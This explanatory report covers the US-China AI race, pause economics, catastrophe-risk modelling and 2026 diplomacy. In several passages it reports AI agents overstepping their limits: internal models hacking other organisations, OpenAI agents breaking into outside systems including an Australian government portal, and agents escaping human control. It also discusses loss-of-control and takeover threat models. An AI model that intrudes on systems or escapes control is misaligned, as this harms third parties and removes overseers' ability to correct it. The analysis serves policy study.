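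Estimates of the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit vary widely by source. Google's threat researchers put it at 0.23%, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). They counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, up from 127 in all of 2025. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) explains that part of the rise in recorded flaws comes from databases adding old ones, which makes the exploited share look smaller. In the forecast covered by that article, the industry forum FIRST expected the number of urgent repairs to stay flat through 2026. However, its forecast of 66,000 recorded flaws for the year has already proved far too low, and counts of exploited flaws have also risen.

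These percentages don't measure damage. One exploited flaw in a hospital system may do more harm than a hundred in software that hardly anyone uses.

The figures do provide evidence against one objection to Glasswing, that finding so many flaws would arm attackers. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, about the same share as for other flaws. They exploited one of the 126 flaws that Glasswing had published. Although Garrity criticises Anthropic's claims about the project, he concluded from these figures that frontier models had so far been more likely to help defenders than attackers. His data end in June, before GLM-5.3 was available.

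A single round of repairs won't be enough. Linux had been one of Glasswing's priorities for six months when OpenAI ran an unreleased model on it for ten days in October. The model built 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine. Each jump in ability exposes new flaws and sets a new deadline for fixing them, so defenders who need longer than the time between jumps will fall further behind with each one.

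A lag of months reduces the total harm from hacking when software makers get the model early and can send fixes straight to users, as they can with browsers and cloud services. It only postpones the harm when owners wait for the first attack before acting, or when nobody produces a fix. It doesn't help against an attacker who already has an equally good model, such as a government that has built or stolen one.

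### Biology has no quick repairs

For biological weapons, Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment, and building better systems to detect outbreaks. Most of these are physical programmes that take years. The first Covid-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally fast, but it still took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence for governments to approve them. Supplying the world took well over another year. Researchers have been working for decades on a universal flu vaccine, which is one of Toner's examples.

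Screening could come sooner, because it needs software and rules instead of factories. But a buyer can look for a company that doesn't screen, so the rules have to cover nearly all suppliers. Governments can also withdraw the rules. Toner points to the screening rules in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Defenders have had some warning about models that help novices make known pathogens. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer before this ability spreads had already begun, since OpenAI had said its models were close to giving meaningful help. If Chinese open-weight models reached that level around spring 2026, as their general scores suggest, the buffer lasted roughly a year. A three-year defence programme that began with the warning would still have had about two years to go.

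With a six-month lag, such a programme would leave people exposed for 30 months instead of 36. If an attack were equally likely in every month, that would prevent about a sixth of the expected attacks. This matters when a single attack could kill millions of people, but the benefit depends entirely on the programme being under way. If governments wait for the first attack, the six months only postpone it. Defence is easier against pathogens than against hacking in one respect, because a good mask works against almost any airborne pathogen, including those that a later model might help design, while a patch closes only one hole. Starting early is therefore worth even more than it is in hacking.

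### Loss of control starts with the leader

Toner says her argument does not cover the danger that people lose control of an AI system. Societies have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. She also suspects that some people who call for strict controls to stop terrorists are at least as worried about an AI takeover, and cite terrorism because it sounds more respectable. If so, their worry about a takeover needs a different defence.

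The exposure formula shows why. Exposure to hacking and biological weapons begins when the ability spreads, L months after the leader first has it. But exposure to loss of control begins as soon as the leading laboratory builds the system, so it lasts for as long as the safety work takes, regardless of the lag.

Nobody knows how long the safety work will take, either. Researchers have no test of whether they have solved the problem of control that is comparable to a software maker's check that a flaw is repaired or a government's count of its masks. Amodei's figure of an extra year or two is therefore only a judgement, and the time would help only if laboratories spent it on safety.

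The lag can still help prevent a second accident. A Chinese laboratory will eventually build a system like one that an American laboratory built months earlier. If American researchers have found a way to control the system by then and shared it, the Chinese laboratory can use their method from the start. If they haven't found one, or have kept it secret to protect their lead, the same accident can happen in both countries.

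## Could the United States slow down alone and keep its lead?

Researchers might need years to learn how to control AI systems more capable than people, and the leading country can get some of that time without anyone's permission. Its companies can stop or slow work on more capable models and focus on safety until the rival has almost caught up, giving up months of their lead for months of safety work.

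The United States may be able to pause alone for a time if its lead over China is large, but if the lead is small, it needs China to pause too. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) favour an internationally coordinated halt and ask how international it has to be, and how soon. They think the research needed before development could safely resume might take decades, and no lead would be long enough to cover that.

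*How to pace the US frontier*, by a group of forecasters at the AI Futures Project, sets out a plan for the United States to slow down first. As a stopgap, the government would make AI companies use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training better models. Later, companies would have to use perhaps 70% to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. If China seemed about to take the lead, the United States would speed up again.

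Companies have already slowed down on a small scale. According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models after some of their internal models hacked other organisations, and largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks that summer to comply with US export controls. That suspension kept finished models from customers, but a company in that position can still train its next model.

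### What the employees asked for

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

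More than 1,300 people had signed by September. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, and Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* lists Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg among the signatories. The signatories are still a small minority of the labs' workforce. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, cites an early count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed, though the share was much higher among the best-known researchers.

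The statement calls for preparation that would make it possible to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. People could sign it without agreeing on when a slowdown should happen or whether it ever should. The Decoder points out that the signatories' comments show how much they disagree. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, wrote that pacing "works only if it is done internationally". John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would like the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

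Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Countries may be in the same position, but only if slowing down alone hurts them from the start. A country with a comfortable lead may be able to slow down for a while without losing much.

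### "The Chinese won't pause"

On September 8, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the US relationship with China on AI, responded to calls for a pause by saying that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". At the same event he said that if China pulled away on AI, nothing else would matter, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*.

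Bessent may well be right that Chinese companies would carry on, but the United States wouldn't necessarily lose its lead soon. Like the futility claim, his reply depends on Chinese companies keeping up their speed without better American models to follow, and he has given reason to doubt that they could. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that he told a congressional committee that Chinese models distill from American ones, and that he called distilling "a polite scientific word for steal". If so, American companies that stopped producing better models would also stop giving Chinese companies better models to copy.

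The AI Futures Project makes the same argument and adds that the algorithms Chinese companies could steal would be worse. It estimates that the American lead is four to eight months but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

The project also argues that racing may not protect the lead. American companies cannot yet keep a determined government out of their computers, so China might steal a superhuman system right after they build it. A country that slowed down while it improved its security might be further ahead when such systems arrived than if it had raced. The project presents this only as a possibility, and it depends on security improving during the slowdown.

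### Why a six-month lead could last a year

Gan turned this dependence into an equation. A follower's progress each month comes from its own research and from diffusion, meaning the spread of knowledge from the leader:

progress per month = own research + 0.106 × remaining gap

Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks, and so does the gain from diffusion. Running Gan's equation for his example of a follower that starts six months behind gives this path:

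| Months since the leader halted | Share of the original gap left | Share of progress from diffusion | Follower's speed compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 81% | 100% |
| 3 | 66% | 70% | 77% |
| 6 | 39% | 53% | 60% |
| 9 | 18% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 42% |

After six months, the follower still has almost two fifths of the gap to close, although a simple reading of the lag would have it level by then. Its own research more than doubles over the year, mostly because its computing power keeps growing. Without that increase, it would slow down even more.

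The arithmetic is easier to follow if the follower's own research stays constant. Call its speed *a*, the gap at the halt *G*, and the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month δ. The follower then catches up after

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months. The ratio δG/a compares what the follower initially gains from the leader with what it works out for itself. If the ratio is close to zero, the catch-up time equals the lag. At a ratio of about four, which means that roughly 80% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, the catch-up time is twice the lag.

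Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgement, then calculated that 81% diffusion would make both true. Nobody has measured that 81%, and it is sensitive to the lead. In the version with constant research, a 12-month catch-up time requires 94% diffusion if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight. The example starts when AI can do all of machine learning engineering, which the project's forecasters expect between 2027 and 2030.

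### How long would the American lead really last?

Twelve months is probably too long. In Gan's example, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed at the same level of ability. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so 13% of the speed corresponds to less than 2% of the leader's computing power. Abiri and Anthropic cite estimates that China has about a tenth of American computing power, which should give it about a third of the speed. Gan calculates that a follower would catch up in 9.1 months at 27% of the leader's speed and in 7.6 months at 42%, which suggests eight or nine months for a follower at a third.

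Recent history gives a similar figure. On Epoch AI's scale, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, when the best Chinese model scored 145 and was about four months behind. No Chinese model reached 150 until Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5. For much of that time, Chinese developers could learn from American models better than GPT-5. If American companies had stopped at GPT-5, China would probably have needed at least eight months to match it. This is a single case, and one earlier Chinese release could have shortened the eight months by a month or two, but it fits the idea that catching up takes longer than the lag.

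Suppose Chinese progress does not depend on American progress, as Bessent implicitly assumes. In Gan's model, a follower that keeps pace entirely through its own research needs 6.0 months to make up a six-month lag, so the United States could still stop for several months without being overtaken. The catch-up time falls well below the lag only if the follower can do research faster than it has so far, for example because it gets far more chips.

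The reply is much stronger against a long pause. If American companies stopped developing new models for two years and Chinese companies did not, Chinese models would overtake American ones on any of these estimates.

The United States could not safely pause for the whole length of its lead, because it would need time to notice that China was close and to restart. Noticing could be hard, since Chinese laboratories may have better models than the ones they have released. Published estimates of the lag also differ by several months, a large difference when deciding when to end a pause.

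A leader that is overtaken could still regain the lead. In Gan's example, a leader waits for 36 months and falls behind its rival, but still reaches the final stage first, at month 39.6, because it restarts with all the computing power it built up while waiting. But the rival in that example does research at only 13% of the leader's speed. A rival with a third of the leader's speed would be harder to overtake again, and it could use its lead before the leader caught up.

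### When slowing down at home makes things worse

The leading country can stay ahead and still end up in a more dangerous world. Gan's model estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of control, as AI advances from doing all machine learning engineering to surpassing the best human scientists in every field. In the model, that advance takes 18 months at full speed. Using a powerful system carries some risk every month, and training a stronger one carries more. Safety research reduces both risks, but the follower learns about safety at half the leader's speed.

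The table gives the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the world when the follower keeps racing at full speed, and how much of that chance comes from catastrophes that begin in the follower's country.

| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe | Part that begins with the follower |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 13% |
| Pauses for 12 months and works on safety | 29% | 10% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives the computing power to customers | 71% | 18% |
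| Spends 5% of its computing power on better models and 25% on safety | 41% | 31% |
| Keeps its own risk below a monthly ceiling | 97% | 47% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 36% |

The absolute numbers mean little, because Gan fitted the model to a 75% chance of catastrophe that the AI Futures Project offers as an example. The comparisons are more informative. In the model, a pause helps far more if the company works on safety than if it only sells more of its existing product.

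The last two policies lower the risk from the leader's own systems from 75% to 65% and 68% respectively, but they slow the leader mostly at the end, when its systems are most capable. The follower then nearly catches up, so the world has two extremely capable systems instead of one, and the developers of the second know less about safety. The first pause in the table avoids this because it comes at the beginning, when both sides' systems are weaker.

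These are two of the policies the AI Futures Project recommends. It wants the slowdown to come late, when going too fast is most dangerous and capable AI systems can help most with safety research. It would also loosen the ceiling if China sped up, whereas the rule Gan tests stays the same however close the follower gets. His result is a good argument against a rigid ceiling, but it doesn't show whether a flexible one would work.

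Going very slowly has a similar problem. Gan calculates that the leader could stay just ahead by using 0.85% of its computing power to build better models, instead of the usual half. Development would then take 47 months instead of 18. If the leader put no more than usual into safety, the chance of catastrophe would be 72%, hardly better than racing, and most of the danger would come from the follower.

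The 29% for a pause depends on a large assumption, that the danger ends everywhere once the leader's AI surpasses all human experts. Gan suggests that the leader might then stop dangerous projects elsewhere. If it can't or won't, and the follower goes on to reach the same level, a 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%. The chance falls to 62% if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader would at full speed, and to 47% if the follower keeps its slower programme but adopts half of what the leader discovers. An American pause would therefore do far more good if American researchers shared their safety methods with China, even without an agreement to stop. The Center for American Progress also suggests that the United States could publish research on controlling AI whether or not China does the same.

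On the more hopeful assumption, a 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, only slightly lower than the 29% if the leader pauses alone. However, a joint pause can last longer if both sides keep to it.

### How rivals behave when the race is close

In Gan's comparison of policies, the follower races at full speed throughout. It doesn't cut back on safety when it sees a chance to win, or slow down when the leader does. Earlier models of AI races covered those choices.

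*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known model of an AI race. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. Its chance of avoiding a disaster equals the safety level it chose.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and each thinks a win by the other would be as bad as a disaster. The leader can then choose a safety level equal to its lead. If it is ahead by 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If it were any more cautious, the other team could win by cutting corners. If each team thinks a win by the other would be only half as bad as a disaster, the follower has less reason to gamble. The leader can then choose a safety level of 0.6 with the same lead,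 and the risk falls to 40%. In both cases, teams with equal capability take no precautions.

In this model, the more the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities, the more risk they take overall. A team that knows its rival is just behind will cut its precautions to stay in front. It has less reason to do so if it doesn't know where it stands, because it might give up safety and gain nothing.

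Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager reached a less gloomy view of information in a 2024 article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. They found that rivals can relax when they discover that they are far apart, but compete harder when they discover that they are close. Races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage makes victory much more likely.

Gan agrees with both earlier models that a wide lead leaves room for caution and a narrow one is dangerous. Unlike them, his model lets the follower learn from the leader and measures the race in months, so it can estimate how long a pause might last. The earlier models are better at predicting how people will behave as a pause ends. A follower that sees the leader standing still has a better chance of winning than before and may drop precautions to take it, so Gan's 29% is probably too optimistic.

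The models also have conflicting implications for how much each side should know. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result is a reason to worry about accurate public estimates of the lag. But a leader that pauses alone needs accurate estimates, or it will restart too late or give up safety work too early. The effect that Emery-Xu, Park and Trager describe would probably change during the pause, because well-informed sides would know that the leader had months to spare at the start and that they were almost level near the end.

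A pause that used up the entire lead would therefore leave the two countries in the most dangerous position these models describe, as equal rivals with strong reasons to hurry. A careful leader would resume development earlier. If China needs eight or nine months to catch up, the United States can pause for five or six months and keep a three-month lead.

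## What have Washington and Beijing agreed, and what does Beijing want?

A pause longer than five or six months would require China to stop too. The two governments have not agreed to such a pause, or to any other limit on what companies in either country may build. By December 2026 they had agreed to hold regular talks about AI, to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to people. American officials say the two governments also made a promise about other military decisions, but it appears in no written statement.

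### Before 2026

Britain invited China to the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, against the wishes of some British politicians. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, asked Rishi Sunak to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak answered that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. China sent a vice-minister and signed the summit's declaration, which acknowledged that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with developers on testing models before release.

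Two weeks later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed to start government talks on AI, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and they issued no joint statement. The two countries cooperated more at the United Nations, where each co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on AI that year.

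In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make, since neither country planned to give that decision to a machine. The agreement still lets both militaries use AI to detect missiles or advise commanders, and bad advice could lead a president to a terrible decision. Little further cooperation followed until 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

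### Beijing in May, Washington in September

President Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which should serve "the progress of human civilization". Bessent described the same conversation but gave a more specific purpose. He told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep non-state actors from getting hold of the most powerful models.

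AI was a small part of the visit for both sides. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the results as deals for American workers, farmers and industry. CSIS, a Washington think tank, judged in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) that Beijing wanted to extend the trade truce, prevent new tariffs and export controls, and gain time. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more hopeful and thought the meeting had given the two countries a more pragmatic setting for AI talks.

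The first round of the dialogue took place in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that it was part of the regular trade consultations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had advised keeping contentious subjects such as chip exports in separate meetings so that the AI talks would go better. The governments instead assigned AI to the officials who negotiate tariffs. These officials have the presidents' attention, which the Geneva delegations may not have had, but a trade dispute can now easily delay the safety talks.

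Xi's visit ended on Friday, September 25. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that day that the presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement. The White House published a list of outcomes late that evening, and China's foreign ministry published its own, an eight-point consensus that also covered tariffs and a trade council, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The two lists nearly match on AI. The Chinese AI terms, as reported in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), are a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

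| Summit in 2026 | China's account | American account | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A government dialogue on AI | A "protocol" to keep powerful models from non-state actors | Which models, and how |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | The same, with AI renamed "super intelligence" | What counts as an incident, and who reports it |
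| Shenzhen, November | More cooperation on AI, which must stay under human control | People involved in major military decisions, and "joint guardrails" | Which decisions, and how much involvement |

The new name was Trump's idea. The White House said both sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and it kept writing "artificial intelligence".

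The incident channel is the most useful thing the two governments have agreed on, and it would be worth having even if they never agreed on anything else. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on how it might help. OpenAI's agents had broken into several outside systems that year, including an Australian government data portal. If such agents got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the United States had attacked it, and an American official would need a way to explain that nobody had ordered the intrusion.

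The channel is still only an outline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether an incident means a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash, and who will answer the call. Companies in each country would also have to tell their government about accidents quickly, because a government can only report those it knows about.

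Xinhua's summary does not mention open-weight models or non-state actors, which were Bessent's concern in May. Two days after the announcement, a reporter told Guo that the arrangement looked more like the narrow American approach than the broad one China had always favoured, and asked whether Beijing was changing its position. According to Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, Guo did not answer directly. He repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and said China was also willing to keep talking to Washington.

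### Shenzhen in November

A week before the next summit, Bessent said in a New York speech that he hoped to build a channel with Beijing for reporting risks and to exchange standards for testing advanced large models before their release, according to the Chinese broadcaster 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). If the summit had delivered this, it would have been the first practical cooperation between the two governments on the dangers of frontier models.

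Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that, in the Chinese account, both sides promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The United States had not yet published its own account. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

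The most specific result came from Bessent, on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that people should take part in "any military decisions" involving AI, but in the same interview he said they should take part before any "major military operation". The first promise would affect daily work, because armies already use AI to help sort drone pictures and pick out possible threats. The second might require only that a general approve an offensive. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks whether approving a whole operation would be enough or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike.

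VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the pledge in any written statement from the talks, and the Chinese ministry's account mentions no limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the pledge. The pledge is broader than the 2024 nuclear promise, but the evidence for it is weaker because both governments put that promise in writing.

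Trump's statements that week are hard to reconcile. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He then told reporters about "joint guardrails" and said he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). He may mean that he will accept a few rules agreed directly with Xi but none from an international body. That would allow for the incident channel but leave very little room for the UN system Beijing says it wants.

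The second round of the AI dialogue was due on November 27, according to United Daily News. Neither government seems to have published anything about it by early December, so it may have taken place quietly, or late, or not at all. Military talks have been more regular. The two armed forces' working group on crisis communication met in Washington on November 2 and 3, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

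Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. АиФ's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports Trump's statement that Xi will attend. The known agenda items are tariff cuts and the trade truce, which expires on January 10, 2027. Neither government has announced an AI agreement for Miami. Kyle Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

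### What Beijing asks for

China set out its general position in the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. China wants AI to stay under human control, and it wants governments to test systems according to how risky they are. It also says every country has an equal right to develop AI, and it objects to exclusive groups, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", Beijing's usual term for sanctions and export controls.

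Chinese officials have kept to this position. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said AI should be an international symphony and not one country's solo. He also asked countries to oppose the overuse of national security as an argument, according to Hoje Macau's *IA* (2026). In November Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council much the same and defended every country's right to use technology for peaceful purposes, according to the Egyptian outlet El Balad. Beijing sees the American chip controls as one of the problems AI governance should fix, while Washington treats them as a separate matter and does not intend to trade them for a safety agreement.

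Beijing also defends open models. An action plan it published in July 2025 called for open-source communities and easier sharing of AI across borders, especially with developing countries. This policy also suits Chinese companies' business. A rule against publishing dangerous weights would formally apply to everyone, but today it would hurt China's best laboratories much more than America's.

China proposed its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in 2025, and representatives of 29 countries, including Brazil, founded it at the Shanghai conference a year later. Hoje Macau cites Epoch AI's estimate that 72% of the AI computing capacity added worldwide between 2022 and June 2026 went to the United States and 10% to China, leaving 18% for all other countries. The organisation appeals to poorer countries because it offers them training, models and a vote. It can do little about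 dangerous abilities at the frontier, because American companies reach them first.

The public evidence on whether China would slow its AI development comes mostly from advisers. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, several of them rejected new calls for caution from Amodei and from Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* quotes Gao Wen, a member of a national AI advisory committee, as saying that development matters more than anything else. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said evidence and the market should set the pace, not powerful people with their own interests.

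These men don't speak for the government, but official policy is in line with their views. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to put AI into most of the economy by 2030, which would be hard to combine with a long halt.

The same experts did support some limits. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals, which is close to what people worried about loss of control are asking for. Gong suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reporting. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the forum, thinks AI has already begun to improve itself. Beijing would probably refuse an American request for a pause, but a request for compulsory incident reporting might match what Chinese experts have already proposed.

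### Who in China handles dangerous abilities?

Foreign governments seeking a Chinese counterpart to the British and American testing institutes usually turn to the China AI Safety and Development Association. It appeared in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a think tank under the industry ministry. The people behind it include Xue, the former diplomat Fu Ying and the computer scientist Andrew Yao.

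The association mainly represents China abroad. Its members can test models and publish research, but the association itself has no large testing staff like the UK institute's, and it cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Its name includes "Development" because Beijing presents safety and growth as one task. The association would be a sensible place to exchange testing methods, but an agreement that required China to enforce something would need a ministry.

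China has binding rules for AI, and in some ways they are stricter than America's. Since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to file its algorithms and pass a security assessment. But those rules mostly concern the content of the chatbot's answers, including whether they are consistent with "core socialist values". They exempt research and models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train a model that is excellent at hacking and still pass every test required for a public service, as long as the service's answers comply with the rules.

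China's official guidance on AI safety has moved faster than its law. In September 2025, a standards committee under China's internet regulator published the second version of its AI safety framework. It covers loss of control over AI, AI help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and faults in an open model spreading to everything built on it. American and British officials worry about largely the same dangers. Companies can ignore the framework, though, because it is only advice.

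Voluntary promises fill some of the gap. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments that included testing their models for dangerous behaviour. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have published a framework with "red lines" for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's filtering of its training data suggest that some companies now take these risks seriously. But Z.ai did release the weights, and no published Chinese rule required it to withhold them.

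### What would China gain or lose by joining?

The follower's interest depends on the kind of limit the agreement sets. Suppose American models score 160 and Chinese models score 152. If both countries stop improving their models today, China stays eight points behind for as long as the agreement lasts. If they instead agree that nobody may go above 165, American developers reach the limit first and have to stop there, and Chinese developers catch up some months later. A follower should prefer the common ceiling, while a leader who cares about staying ahead may prefer the freeze.

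Even if both countries had equally capable models, the United States could use its tenfold advantage in computing power to run about ten times more copies of a model at the ceiling than China could. An agreement that also froze the number of chips would make that advantage permanent. Chinese officials have objected to technological monopolies for years, and they could hardly sign such an agreement without asking for something large in return.

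The most obvious offer, better access to chips, may be worth less to Beijing than Americans assume. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were still ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips. Renting computing power abroad, which Washington has just restricted, matters more to Moonshot and Alibaba.

China would also gain information. Talks about testing methods would reveal what American officials look for in a new model, and therefore something about what unreleased American models can do. This would help Chinese laboratories compete as well as avoid accidents, so American officials will want to limit what they share. China would have to reveal information too, because any serious check on compliance would show how many smuggled chips it has and how good its unreleased models are.

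Status is a smaller benefit for China, which already has some of it. Bessent calls the two countries "AI superpowers", and a private channel with Washington confirms that rank without Beijing giving anything up. But such a channel is hard to reconcile with China's claim to speak for countries that the AI boom has left behind. Stephen Jackson, the UN's representative in Beijing, warned in Macau that two countries were at the front while the other 191 UN members risked falling behind.

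The strongest reason for China not to join an agreement is that it would do best if the United States paused alone, because Chinese companies would catch up without giving anything up. But Bessent has ruled out a unilateral pause for now, which makes Beijing's consent valuable. The more firmly American politicians believe that pausing without China is futile, the more they will have to concede to get China to sign. China also has another reason to want an agreement, because an AI system that escaped from an American laboratory would spread beyond the United States.

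### Why neither side trusts the other

The US rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect on November 19, the same day Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to cooperate more on AI, which gave Chinese sceptics another reason to doubt American promises. China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the meeting the friendliest of the year, but told The Straits Times that it would not change America's choice to compete and that China "need not harbour excessive illusions". Sky News Arabia reports that in a later dispute over warnings to American companies in China, the commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards because the United States has itself used export controls and sanctions for years.

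Beijing also has to consider how long any American promise would last. Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", but he has only two years left in office. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats in the Congress that takes office in January to press for tighter chip controls, and an informal understanding between the two presidents would not bind them. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI when he returned to the White House. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that a concession made today would last longer than whatever China got in return.

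Part of American distrust is a worry about Chinese influence in international bodies. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said Chinese companies were trying to shape global standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and told officials to counter Chinese influence in the bodies that set them. Chinese companies have proposed such standards at the UN's telecommunications agency, and poorer countries often adopt that agency's standards as their own rules. The worry could now extend to a Beijing-backed organisation with 29 founding members.

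Bessent goes further and says that any AI-based attack now comes from Chinese models, and gives this as a reason for American laboratories to stay ahead. His claim about the attacks is wrong, because the Chinese spying operation of 2025 used Claude and the agents that escaped in July 2026 were OpenAI's.

The worry about standards is reasonable for rules on what a chatbot may say, since China's rules require political loyalty, but it is much weaker for the dangers Bessent raised in May. Testing whether a model can help someone make a virus does not depend on who governs the country running the test, and neither does phoning to report that an AI agent has escaped human control.

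## Is the gap a reason to bring China into an agreement, or to wait?

Distrust makes an agreement harder to reach, but the United States may still need one. Some people think China is so close behind that no rule can work without it. Others look at the same lag and conclude that the United States should protect or extend its lead before it negotiates anything important.

### The argument for including China

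A week before the British summit of 2023, Alex Petropoulos, in *Without China onside, Sunak’s global AI safety summit will be pointless*, argued that China could quickly catch up with Western companies or overtake them, and that people could copy a dangerous model cheaply across borders. Everyone is therefore only as safe as the least cautious developer in the world allows. Written out in steps, the argument is:

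1. A rule that keeps only American companies from a dangerous ability stops working once Chinese companies have that ability.
2. Chinese companies will have it within months.
3. A rule that works for only a few months is not worth having.
4. Therefore, a rule worth having must bind Chinese companies too.

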